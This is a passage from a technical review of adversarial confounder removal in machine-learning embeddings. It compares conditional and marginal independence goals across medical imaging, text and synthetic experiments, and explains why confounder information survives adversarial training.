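Neither adversary removed much information about sex. Probes still predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.95, and within-class probes scored between 0.92 and 0.96. The conditioned adversary also had the larger equalized-odds gap on both tasks, although its goal implies a smaller one. The standard deviations of those gaps range from 0.015 to 0.042, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but these results give no evidence that conditioning helps.

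The conditioned adversary may not have pushed towards conditional independence as intended, because Parikh and colleagues cite CDAN for its design, and CDAN in theory pushes towards marginal independence. Either way, the experiment cannot show what successful conditional removal would do, because both adversaries left information about sex in the embedding.

### CF-Net and the choice of class

An adversary can do better than this on medical images. Zhao and colleagues designed CF-Net (confounder-free neural network), which trains its adversary only on cases with the same target value, or on a sample in which the target and confounder are unrelated. The encoder and predictor still train on every case. The adversary is scored by the squared correlation between the true and predicted confounder, so the method can handle continuous confounders such as age.

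The first task was to recognise HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy controls. The patients were older on average (51 versus 45 years). Zhao and colleagues trained the adversary only on the controls because HIV accelerates brain ageing, and they wanted to remove the effects of normal ageing but keep those of the disease.

On a subset of patients and controls matched for age, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) rose from 68.4% without an adversary to 74.2% with CF-Net (p = 0.035). The network without an adversary identified only 36% of the younger patients, apparently because it associated youth with health, while CF-Net identified 63%. The predictions of a new probe for age, trained and tested on controls, had a correlation of 0.12 with true age under CF-Net, down from 0.95 without an adversary. These comparisons show that the adversary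 helped, but they do not isolate the effect of conditioning, because CF-Net was compared only with a network that had no adversary.

A second task, predicting the sex of 674 adolescents, again from brain scans, does include an unconditioned adversary. The confounder was a score for pubertal development, and the girls were further into puberty than boys of the same age. Zhao and colleagues trained the adversary on everyone, on girls only or on boys only, and tested each resulting model on all participants and on a subset of 200 boys and 200 girls matched for puberty score.

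| Adversary trained on | Everyone | Matched subset | Earlier puberty | Later puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Boys and girls together | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

The ordinary network tended to mistake girls in earlier puberty for boys and identified 68% of them correctly. The unconditioned adversary lowered this accuracy to 57%, worsening the bias it was supposed to remove. Training the adversary on boys raised the accuracy to 87%.

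On the matched subset, conditioning on girls improved on the unconditioned result by only one percentage point, while conditioning on boys improved on it by five. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the puberty scores, which spanned the full range among boys but were rarely low among girls. An adversary trained on girls therefore had few examples of early puberty in scans to learn from, and gave the encoder little training signal to remove that information.

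The chosen class should therefore contain enough cases across the confounder's whole range, and the confounder should affect it in the way that developers want to remove. The choice in the HIV task was based on the second criterion. In the sex task, either class was acceptable in theory, and the choice of boys was based on the results. The 88.5% is therefore the best of three attempts, and so somewhat optimistic. It is also only 1.2 points above the ordinary network on the matched subset, or about five participants out of 400. The improvement in earlier puberty is larger and statistically significant (p = 0.039), though it is one of several comparisons.

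Zhao and colleagues did not report an adversary trained on both sexes and conditioned on sex. Their experiment compares an adversary trained on both sexes pooled with one trained only on boys, so it does not show whether full conditioning would work better than the boys-only version.

The third task was estimating bone age from 12,611 radiographs of children's hands, with sex as the confounder. The boys were on average 16 months older than the girls. Because bone age is continuous, there was no single class to condition on. Zhao and colleagues instead took children with bone ages between 75 and 175 months and resampled them to get 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls in each ten-month interval. In this sample, bone age gives almost no information about sex, so removing it from the embedding would do little to stop the adversary from predicting sex.

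The average error fell from 13.8 months without an adversary to 11.2 months with the resampled one. The unconditioned adversary did about as well as no adversary. Age and sex had roughly the same association in the test images as in the training images, so the lower error is hard to explain by removal alone. Training partly on a balanced sample may also have helped.

### A case where the conditional goal is provably right

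In medical data, researchers can rarely be sure which information an ideal classifier would use. *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by specifying how the data arise. An underlying signal S determines the target Y and appears in the image X. The confounder C also affects the image. In the training data, C depends on S because of how the images were collected, but the two are independent when the classifier is used.

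One example is a camera system that warns drivers about aquaplaning. Photographing cars on flooded public roads is dangerous, so the images of aquaplaning all come from a test facility. The water is the signal and the background is the confounder. The model does not fit problems where the association between the target and the confounder continues after training, such as when sex affects absence from work through pregnancy.

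Their theorem covers the linear case with a single target variable. Suppose that

C = aS + bN and Y = kS,

where N is noise that is independent of S. The best classifier recovers S from the image and outputs Ŷ = kS, which equals Y. Its covariance with the confounder is

cov(Ŷ, C) = ka · var(S),

which is not zero unless the training data have no association (a = 0), the signal never varies or the target doesn't depend on it. A marginal penalty therefore punishes the best classifier. The conditional version subtracts the part that Y explains:

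cov(Ŷ, C) − cov(Ŷ, Y) cov(Y, C) / var(Y) = ka · var(S) − ka · var(S) = 0.

A conditional penalty does not change which classifier is best if the image determines the target exactly. In that case, the best classifier's prediction Ŷ is fixed once Y is known, so it cannot reveal anything more about C. The theorem does not show that training finds this classifier, and it does not cover targets that the image determines only partly.

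### Crosses, squares, cats and dogs

Reimers and colleagues then tested the prediction on artificial images of eight by eight pixels, each showing a green or violet cross or square. In the training data, every cross was green and every square was violet. Shape and colour were independent in the test data, so a classifier that relied only on the wrong feature would be right half the time there.

Even though the shape gives away the colour in this experiment, conditioning on shape still leaves colour information to remove, because the colours vary slightly within each shape. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues added noise to each pixel and recorded the image's average colour as a number, as described in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021), a preprint of the same work. Some crosses are therefore a little greener than others, and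 a conditional loss can detect whether the network responds to that difference.

The table compares marginal and conditional versions of several losses by average test accuracy over 100 training runs, with standard errors of about one to two percentage points. Two of the losses, mutual information and HSIC (a kernel-based measure), estimate dependence directly and need no adversary. The maximum-correlation loss trains two networks to find the strongest correlation between functions of the embedding and of the confounder. The correlation adversary, a simpler design by Adeli and colleagues, predicts the confounder from the embedding. The last row is the study's reimplementation of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's adversary, without and with the true label as an input.

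| | Shape as target: marginal | Shape as target: conditional | Colour as target: marginal | Colour as target: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 86.7% |
| Correlation adversary | 74.7% | 83.6% | 77.6% | 83.0% |
| Adversary of Zhang and colleagues | 73.6% | 74.7% | 83.7% | 75.0% |

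The untreated network classified 81.9% of the images correctly when shape was the target and 79.1% when colour was. The first four conditional losses beat both their marginal versions and the untreated network in each setup, but when shape was the target, their advantage over the untreated network was only two to four points, within about two standard errors.

Comparing the marginal and conditional versions of each loss is the most informative part of the study, provided that nothing else changed. According to the preprint's list of settings, only conditioning changed for the first three losses when colour was the target, and it added between 4 and 28 points. With shape as the target, some pairs also differed in other ways. The marginal HSIC loss, for instance, had about a twentieth of the weight of the conditional one.

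The adversary given the label did not follow the pattern, scoring below the untreated network in both setups. With colour as the target, it was almost nine points worse than the same adversary without the label, although both used the same learning rate, weight and number of training rounds. Reimers and colleagues discuss it with the unconditional methods, which makes the division between marginal and conditional methods look clearer than it was.

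For a more realistic test, they used photographs of cats and dogs, with light or dark fur as the confounder. They made eleven training sets of 2,469 images each, varying the percentages of dogs and cats with dark fur in steps of ten points. For example, 10% of the dogs and 90% of the cats had dark fur in one set, and 90% of the dogs and 10% of the cats did in another. In the test images, fur colour was not associated with species. The table gives accuracy for some of the training sets, averaged over three runs.

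| Dogs with dark fur in training | Untreated | Marginal HSIC | Conditional HSIC | Adversary without label | Adversary with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% | 73.1% |

Conditional HSIC beat marginal HSIC in every training set that had an association, generally by more when the association was stronger. It beat the untreated network by less, at most 1.8 points, and was a point worse than it at 60%. No method reached 63% at 0% or 100%, where fur colour and species coincided completely. Because fur colour was a yes-or-no label, it did not vary within a species in those two sets, which left no variation for a conditional loss to use.

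The adversary given the label scored below the untreated network in all eight training sets with a partial association. It did better than the adversary without the label in four of these sets and worse in the other four.

### Conditioning as a goal and as a training method

The theorem supports conditional independence as a goal. The poor results of the adversary that received the label show that giving an adversary the label does not always achieve this goal, which does not contradict the theorem.

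One likely reason is that the adversary can predict the confounder well without using the embedding. In the artificial images, the label predicts the confounder almost perfectly, so an adversary that receives both the label and the embedding can eliminate nearly all of its error using the label. The embedding can improve its predictions only slightly, which gives the encoder little useful guidance about what to remove. The conditional correlation losses instead subtract what the label explains from both variables and measure the correlation between the remainders, so a small remainder can still have a large effect on the loss. The correlation adversary improved when Reimers and colleagues conditioned it in this way, which suggests that the problem is not adversarial training in general.

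Weak guidance does not fully explain the low scores, because it should leave the encoder performing about as well as the untreated network, not worse. In the artificial tests, the reimplemented adversary used a learning rate 100 times as high as the untreated network's, and Reimers and colleagues note that such settings influence whether a network relies on shape or colour. The low scores may therefore be partly due to the learning rate.

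Experiments by Han and colleagues also suggest that how the adversary receives the label matters. Besides their own design, they tried giving the adversary the label as a plain input and training one adversary per class. The table lists the fairness scores for these alternatives alongside the earlier ones, under the same limit on lost accuracy.

| | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditioned adversary | 92.9 | 62.0 |
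| Larger unconditioned adversary | 92.0 | 62.1 |
| Label as a plain input | 93.7 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per class | 95.3 | 65.5 |
| Shared and class-specific layers | 95.2 | 63.7 |

The plain input made little difference on the tweets, and on the biographies it did worse than no conditioning. The two designs with class-specific parts did better on both datasets. An unconditioned adversary with more parameters than the shared design gained almost nothing, so size alone does not explain their advantage. Scores vary by one to five points between runs, so the ranking of the two best designs is uncertain.

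Even the conditional losses that improved accuracy may not have produced conditional independence. In the preprint, Reimers and colleagues tested whether each trained network satisfied equalized odds. With shape as the target, none of the 300 networks trained with their three conditional losses passed any of the three statistical tests. With colour as the target, nearly all of them passed, but so did nearly all the untreated networks. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the conditional losses improved training, but not that they achieved conditional independence.

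### How far do the results agree?

The studies by Parikh, Zhao, Reimers and their colleagues agree despite using different methods and different kinds of test data, which makes their findings more convincing. Parikh and colleagues tested on data with the same association between confounder and target as the training data. An untreated classifier can use the confounder there, so some of the accuracy lost through marginal removal might be an advantage that would disappear on data without the association. Reimers and colleagues tested on images without any association, where the confounder does not help, and marginal HSIC still scored below the untreated network in most cases. An unconditioned adversary gave a similar result on the matched subset in the adolescent study. Together, the studies are good evidence that pursuing marginal independence under a strong association removes useful signal,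 and that a conditional goal can avoid most of the loss.

The evidence for conditioning an adversary specifically is weaker. None of the three studies both compares an unconditioned adversary with one conditioned on every class and confirms, using new probes within each class, that the conditioned one removed the confounder. The flows come closest to a controlled comparison of marginal and conditional removal, but they are not adversaries. CF-Net removed age well in the HIV study, but Zhao and colleagues tested this only in the healthy class, which was the class they trained the adversary on.

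The studies also provide little evidence about the two-hospital problem. Parikh et al. and Reimers et al. created or strengthened the associations by selecting cases. This leaves the cases within each class much as they were, but real hospitals may also differ in how severe or unusual their cases are. Zhao et al. used naturally occurring associations but drew their test cases from the same cohorts as their training cases. None of the three studies tested a classifier on scans from a hospital absent from training.

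## When is conditioning on the target the wrong choice?

Whether conditional independence is the right goal depends on how the input, the target and the confounder came to be related, which may be impossible to determine from the data alone.

### Does the target cause the input?

A common test of a text classifier is to change something irrelevant, such as the cuisine named in a restaurant review, and see whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this test into a definition. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to C if

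f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for all values c and c′,

where X(c) is the input as it would have been if C had been c and nothing else had differed. Such a predictor uses only the part of the input that C does not affect. Let S be that part.

Nobody can observe the same review written with two different sentiments, so ordinary data cannot confirm this property directly. But the causal structure implies an independence between S and C that ordinary data can test. In the first structure, the target causes the input:

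S ← Y ↔ C → other features of X

The double arrow is an association without direct causation, which may come from a common cause or from data selection. For example, let X be a film review, Y its star rating and C the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion and the genre both shape the text. Fans of romantic comedies may also rate films more generously than horror fans do. S is connected to the genre only through the rating, so S gives no further information about the genre once we know the rating. The matching goal is therefore conditional independence. Medical scans usually have this structure, because a disease changes the image.

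In the second structure, the input causes the target:

S → Y ↔ C → other features of X

Let X be a product review, Y whether readers vote it helpful, and C its sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the votes. The type of product may be a common cause of sentiment and votes, if book reviews are more positive and book buyers vote more generously. S and C are now both connected to Y but not to each other, so the matching goal is marginal independence.

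Conditioning on the target does harm in this second case. Suppose half of all reviews are about books and half are about clothing, and half of each group are clear. Every book review is positive, every clothing review is negative, and readers find a review helpful if it is clear or about a book. Overall, clear and unclear reviews are equally likely to be positive. Among helpful reviews, however, all the unclear ones are about books and therefore positive, while half of the clear ones are negative. A conditioned adversary would therefore penalise an embedding that contained only clarity, the feature the developers want to keep.

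There is one exception. Conditional independence is again the matching goal if the input causes the target, the association comes only from selecting cases by Y and C, and the other features add no information about Y once we know S and C.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews with a language model, using a penalty on differences between the groups' predictions instead of an adversary. The confounder was sentiment. The target was either helpfulness, which the text causes, or whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which affects the text. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both cases, while the marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and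 the target changed. Without a penalty, the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance once the association had reversed far enough. The researchers knew the causal structure because they had created these associations, whereas developers usually have to assume it.

A predictor can satisfy the right independence condition without being counterfactually invariant, because independence is a property of groups, while counterfactual invariance is defined for individual inputs. One alternative is to generate a counterfactual version of each input. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used artificial radiographs, with C changed, as extra training data. Under the strongest bias, this reduced a measure of the classifier's reliance on the shortcut from 0.593 to 0.115. The method assumes no unobserved confounders. It also needs a clear meaning for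 "the same scan with a different C", which is easier to give for a scanner than for a patient's sex, since sex affects anatomy as well as disease.

### What if the association will not change?

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call a marginally independent embedding effective if it lacks information about C that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it is as informative about Y as the input is. They prove that no such embedding can be both when the training and test data have the same distribution.

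A short argument explains the result. An ideal ordinary embedding keeps only what helps predict the target, namely the probability p(y|x). If Z is as informative about Y as the input, it also determines this probability. Z must therefore contain at least as much information about C as the ordinary embedding does. (The published proof assumes that a marginally independent embedding ignores every feature that C affects. The three-valued embedding in the hospital example is an exception, but the argument here does not need that assumption.)

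The same reasoning applies to within-class leakage, so conditioning does not avoid the problem. Real networks often keep more information than the task requires, and an adversary may remove the surplus without harm. But if the association will not change, removing it should not improve accuracy either, except perhaps by reducing overfitting when data are scarce.

Jones and colleagues then did 660 training runs on five medical image datasets, with sex, age, race or skin type as the confounder. On the original data, an unconditioned adversary did no better than ordinary training and sometimes did worse. They also deleted, relabelled as negative or blurred half of the positive training cases in one group, and tested on unaltered data. The adversary helped only when they had blurred the images and the group was easy to identify from them. Where the group was hard to identify, accuracy fell substantially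 for both groups. An adversary conditioned on the target showed the same trends.

These results are a reason not to use either adversary by default. They do not show which goal is better, because the two adversaries had separately chosen weights (1 and 0.05) and the study did not report how much within-class leakage remained.

The main reply is that developers often want protection against a change in the association. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove that conditional independence gives this protection when the target causes the input. For example, if a classifier misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals, and half of all patients are ill, its overall error rate is 15% however the ill patients are divided between the hospitals. The proof assumes that the distribution of scans among ill patients,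 and among healthy ones, stays the same at each hospital.

Makar and D'Amour also note that their account of the best such classifier holds only if a model can recover signs of the disease from the input without knowing the group. That is plausible for pneumonia in men and women, but heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

### What if the groups differ within a class?

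A diagnosis of "ill" can cover mild and severe disease, or several subtypes. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues argue that conditional independence hides real differences between groups in such cases.

Suppose 300 of hospital A's 400 ill patients have severe disease, but only 25 of hospital B's 100 do. Conditional independence requires each embedding value to be shared by the same proportion of ill patients at both hospitals. If A's 300 severe cases, 75% of its ill patients, all have one value, then 75 of B's ill patients must have it too. At least 50 of those 75 have mild disease, so the same embedding value indicates severe disease at A and mostly mild disease at B.

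The encoder could instead discard severity altogether, but severity usually affects how visible a disease is. A classifier that detects 95% of severe cases and 55% of mild ones at both hospitals detects 85% of ill patients at A and 65% at B. To equalise these rates, it would have to treat equally ill patients differently depending on their hospital, or become worse at telling severe disease from health.

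If severity is recorded, the adversary can receive it along with the diagnosis, so that it compares only patients with equally severe disease. Another option is to train the adversary only on healthy patients, as CF-Net did in its HIV study. Parikh and colleagues point out that developers who only want equal error rates at one decision threshold do not need to align the whole embedding. None of these options reveals a difference in severity that was not recorded.

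### What if the labels are biased?

Conditioning the adversary on the target assumes that the recorded target is correct. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, give the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime, using records that show only reported and prosecuted crimes. If race affects the chance of prosecution but not the chance of committing a crime, the appropriate goal is marginal independence from race.

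The hospital example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half the patients at each hospital are truly ill, but A records 60% of its healthy patients as ill and B records 60% of its ill patients as healthy. The recorded totals are 400 and 100, as before. Suppose also that a scan reveals the true disease and the hospital but not whether the record is wrong. The last three rows show the percentage of patients that a classifier trained on these records would call ill.

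| | A, truly ill | A, truly healthy | B, truly ill | B, truly healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Recorded as ill | 250 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| No adversary | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Marginal independence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Conditional independence | 100% | 27% | 73% | 0% |

Without an adversary, the classifier learns to call everybody at A ill and everybody at B healthy. The most informative marginally independent embedding encodes exactly the true disease status. That embedding fails the conditional test, because only 62.5% of the patients recorded as ill at A are truly ill, whereas all of those recorded as ill at B are. The most informative conditionally independent embedding therefore retains part of the labelling bias. It satisfies equalized odds for the recorded diagnoses but not for the true ones.

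The same counts can therefore justify either choice. Conditional independence is the better goal if the counts reflect true disease rates, and marginal independence is better if they reflect labelling habits. If disease rates and labelling habits both differ, neither goal recovers the true rates.

In practice, the advantage of the marginal goal may be small. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the unconditioned adversary gave little benefit when half of one group's positive cases were mislabeled. Correcting the labels, where possible, deals with the problem more directly.

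### What happens to calibration?

A risk score is calibrated within groups if, among patients with the same score, the same proportion are ill in each group and the score equals that proportion. Conditional independence generally rules this out when prevalence differs. By Bayes' rule, at either hospital,

odds of illness given z = [p(z | ill) / p(z | healthy)] × odds of illness at that hospital.

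Conditional independence makes the ratio in brackets the same at both hospitals. The overall odds of illness are 4 to 1 at A and 1 to 4 at B, so for any given embedding the odds of illness are 16 times as high at A. If a classifier detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, 97% of its positive predictions are correct at A but only 69% at B. A doctor who treats positive predictions from both hospitals alike will overtreat patients at B.

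Parikh and colleagues measured the gap between average predicted risk and actual prevalence in each of two groups, then compared the gaps. For edema on chest radiographs, the gaps differed by 1 percentage point without removal, 7 with conditional removal and 10 with marginal removal. On the Dutch census data, the corresponding differences were 22, 23 and 44 points. Conditional removal thus harmed calibration less than marginal removal did, and on the Dutch data it added little to a difference that was already large.

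It also follows from the equation that if the embedding is conditionally independent of the hospital, developers can restore calibration by multiplying the odds by a single factor for each hospital. This requires the local prevalence but no retraining. The same method works at a third hospital if the embeddings of its ill patients are distributed like those of ill patients at the first two, and likewise for healthy patients. The corrected scores are no longer conditionally independent of the hospital, so developers have to choose between calibration and conditional independence for the final score.

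For some data, calibration is the appropriate goal. Anthis and Veitch describe a bank that predicts loan repayment from financial records but has data only on people who chose that bank, a choice that depended partly on their finances and their group. This selection links the useful financial features to the group, even among people with the same repayment outcome. An adversary would therefore penalise those features whether or not it was conditioned on the target. Calibration permits them, because the group adds no information about repayment once the bank knows those features.

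### What if somebody reuses the embedding?

Conditional independence given one target does not imply conditional independence given another. Suppose an embedding identifies both collapsed lungs and pneumonia perfectly, and that among patients without a collapsed lung, 30% at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have pneumonia. Information about pneumonia then helps identify the hospital among these patients, so training against an adversary conditioned on collapsed lung will push that information out of the embedding.

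*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. If two targets are genuinely different, no embedding can both allow perfect prediction of each and guarantee that every classifier satisfies equalized odds for each, unless each target is equally prevalent in the two groups. Marginal independence doesn't depend on the target, but whether it holds depends on the population. The paper also shows that no embedding that varies between people can guarantee equal positive rates in every population.

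*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained embeddings with one target and tested them on others. Performance fell when the new target correlated weakly with the original one, and on some health-record tasks the gap in positive predictions between groups was larger than with untreated data.

In reply, *Fair Representation* (2021) argues that an embedding can still guarantee approximate fairness for unknown targets if developers accept weaker class separation. The health-record experiment by Madras and colleagues also gives some support for reusing an embedding, but anyone who does so should repeat the within-class tests with the new target.

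### What if the confounder must stay secret?

So far, the aim has been a better or fairer classifier. Sometimes the aim is instead to keep C secret. If a hospital shares embeddings with a company and does not want the company to infer C, any way the company could do so matters, even if no classifier uses the information.

Conditioning the adversary on the target lets the embedding keep any confounding information that the target itself reveals. In the hospital example, an embedding that encodes only the diagnosis is enough to identify the correct hospital for 80% of scans. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues call this the task's fundamental leakage in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), and it corresponds to the label-only ceiling. This leakage can be hard to foresee. For example, the label "attractive" was informative about gender in a collection of face photographs.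 The leakage also grows with the number of targets. In a simulation by Petersen and colleagues, guesses of a person's group from disease labels alone became steadily more accurate as the researchers added diseases whose prevalence differed between the groups.

Marginal independence prevents these inferences for somebody who has only the embedding. It fails once that person learns the target. The extreme case is the single-bit example from He and colleagues, in which Z is the exclusive-or of two independent fair bits, Y and C. It reveals nothing about C until Y is known, and then reveals it completely: I(Z;C) = 0, but I(Z;C|Y) = 1 bit. This embedding is useless for predicting Y on its own, but useful embeddings can have the same weakness. What somebody with both the embedding and the target can learn about C is

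I(Z,Y;C) = I(Y;C) + I(Z;C|Y).

The diagnosis-only embedding and the diagnosis together give 0.278 bits of information about the hospital. With the three-valued embedding, the total is 0.278 + 0.322 = 0.6 bits, even though that embedding is marginally independent of the hospital. If the company will learn the diagnosis anyway, the marginally independent embedding therefore protects the hospital's identity less well. The conditional goal is then the best available, because no embedding can bring the total below I(Y;C).

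These limits concern one chosen confounder. An embedding can hide every attribute beyond what the target reveals if the input determines the target, since the embedding can then be the target itself. Stadler and colleagues prove that if every input leaves some doubt about the target, any useful embedding reveals extra information about some attribute, and at least as much as the embedding's usefulness on their measure. In their tests on face photographs, gradient reversal reduced the leakage of the chosen attribute, but the leakage of another attribute always exceeded the embedding's usefulness. An embedding that hides the hospital may therefore still reveal the patient's age or sex.

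### Which facts decide the choice?

| Fact about the data or its use | Suitable goal |
|---|---|
| The target causes the input, the labels are sound and the association may change | Conditional independence |
| The input causes the target, and a common cause links the target to C | Marginal independence |
| Labelling differs between groups, but true prevalence does not | Marginal independence, or better labels |
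| Severity or subtype differs between groups | Conditional independence given severity or subtype as well |
| The association will persist and only accuracy matters | No removal |
| C must stay hidden from somebody who will not learn Y | Marginal independence |
| C must stay hidden from somebody who will learn Y | Conditional independence |

More than one row may apply, and the goals may conflict. A hospital that wants an accurate classifier and wants to hide where its patients came from may need two embeddings, one for its own use and one to share.

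Developers usually have to look outside the training data for these facts. For instance, to find out whether two hospitals differ in disease or in labelling, they can ask one group of radiologists to relabel a sample of scans from both, without telling them which hospital each scan came from.

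## Why does information survive adversarial training?

A real adversary is rarely the best possible one, so an encoder can defeat it without removing the confounder.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed that the adversary's failure can be misleading. They trained encoders on tweets with gradient reversal, froze them, and then trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the confounder from the embeddings. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. The target was either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, and the confounder was the author's race (with dialect as a stand-in), gender or age. Every combination of target and confounder was equally common, so an attacker could get no more than 50% accuracy from embeddings that contained only the target.

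In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0%, about chance, after 50 passes through the data. The attacker still reached 56.0% on the same tweets, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other experiments gave similar results, with the adversary at about 50% each time.

| Target and confounder | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
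|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

One possible explanation is that the encoder overfit, learning to remove the information from the embeddings of its training tweets but not from those of other tweets. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the original training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. These attackers were right 58 to 64% of the time, so the information remained in the embeddings of the training tweets too.

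### What did later tests find?

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with eight methods and six datasets. They replaced the single attacker with automated machine learning, which searches over many kinds of classifier and their settings. The attackers still predicted the confounder well above chance from the gradient-reversal model's embeddings at many or all adversary strengths. On the COMPAS reoffending data, that model's decisions were fair by the study's measure even though attackers could still predict the confounder from its embeddings. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the final classifier predicts the target poorly, because such a classifier also tends to treat the groups alike.

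They also offer a theoretical reason. If every layer of a network is one-to-one, one could in principle reconstruct the input from the embedding, so I(Z;C) = I(X;C) whatever the adversary does. They apply this to networks with one-to-one activation functions, but such a network can still discard information if its weights map different inputs to the same values, as can happen when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The theorem therefore gives a reason to doubt that removal has happened, but it doesn't prove that removal is impossible. In their experiments, methods that added noise or rounded the embedding to a few values did reduce prediction of C to chance when applied strongly enough.

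Tests from 2026 give mixed results. On chest radiographs, the adversaries of Parikh and colleagues removed little information about sex. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had more success with gradient reversal on tabular data. The AUROC for predicting the confounder was 0.542 at λ = 25, compared with 0.746 without an adversary. But these results came from linear probes, which can miss a great deal of information. *FairSplit* (2026) divides an embedding into a part that should contain the confounder and a part that should not. With features from CLIP, a large image model, linear probes on the second part were right 50 to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, but probes with two hidden layers recovered the confounder in every setting.

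### Weak and slow adversaries

An encoder can hide information from a weak adversary by encoding it in very small differences. Suppose the embedding z is a single number, 0.01 for scans from hospital A and −0.01 for scans from B, and the adversary again gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wz)). The sign of z identifies the hospital perfectly, but with w = 1 the adversary gives the correct hospital a probability of only 50.25%. Its loss is 0.993 bits, close to the 1 bit it would get by giving each hospital 50%. A new probe with w = 500 gives the correct hospital a probability of 99.3% from the same embedding.

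The adversary's learning speed matters as well as its size, because the encoder changes at every step and the adversary is always learning from embeddings that are about to go out of date. If the adversary relies on one number in the embedding, the encoder can move the information about the hospital to another number that the adversary currently ignores. The attacker has an easier task because the embeddings no longer change while it learns, which may be why it did better than an adversary with the same architecture.

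The adversary also learns slowly about rare features. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten encoders and ten attackers, and looked for tweets where at least nine attackers correctly predicted the author's race. The words in these tweets were rarer in the training data than those in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word appears in few training steps, so the encoder has few chances to learn to neutralise it.

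Making the adversary larger did not reliably remove more information. Elazar and Goldberg increased its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000. For sentiment and race, every larger adversary left slightly more information than the original. For age, 500 units lowered the attacker's accuracy from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 8,000 raised it to 59.8%. The lack of any pattern suggests that differences between training runs account for much of this. Whatever the adversary's size, whoever receives the embeddings may have a more powerful model than the one used to clean them, as *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) pointed out.

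### Why is a wrong adversary different from an ignorant one?

The usual objective rewards the encoder for raising the adversary's loss. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, used a three-category example to show why this can go wrong. Suppose a scan comes from the first of three hospitals. The table gives the adversary's loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct hospital, and the entropy of its prediction, which depends on all three probabilities. The last row adds a more extreme case to their example.

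| Probabilities for hospitals 1, 2 and 3 | Loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 | 1.58 | 1.46 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 6.64 | 0.16 |

An encoder trained to maximise the loss gains nothing by moving from the second row to the first, even though the adversary favours hospital 3 in the second row and no hospital in the first. The loss is highest in the last row, where the adversary assigns almost all the probability to the wrong hospital. If the encoder gets there by giving scans from hospital 1 the embeddings that scans from hospital 3 used to have, and moving the scans from hospital 3 elsewhere, the embeddings are as informative as before, and a new probe only has to learn the new arrangement. Similarly, Elazar and Goldberg count 43% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no confounder as the same leakage as 57%, because reversing every prediction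 turns one into the other.

Roy and Boddeti therefore train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's predictions, while the adversary still learns to predict the confounder. With the best possible adversary, this is equivalent to maximising the adversary's loss, since its average loss and average entropy both equal H(C|Z). The two objectives differ only when the adversary is imperfect, as it always is in practice. The entropy objective also lets the encoder learn from cases whose confounder is unrecorded, because computing the entropy doesn't require the confounder's true value.

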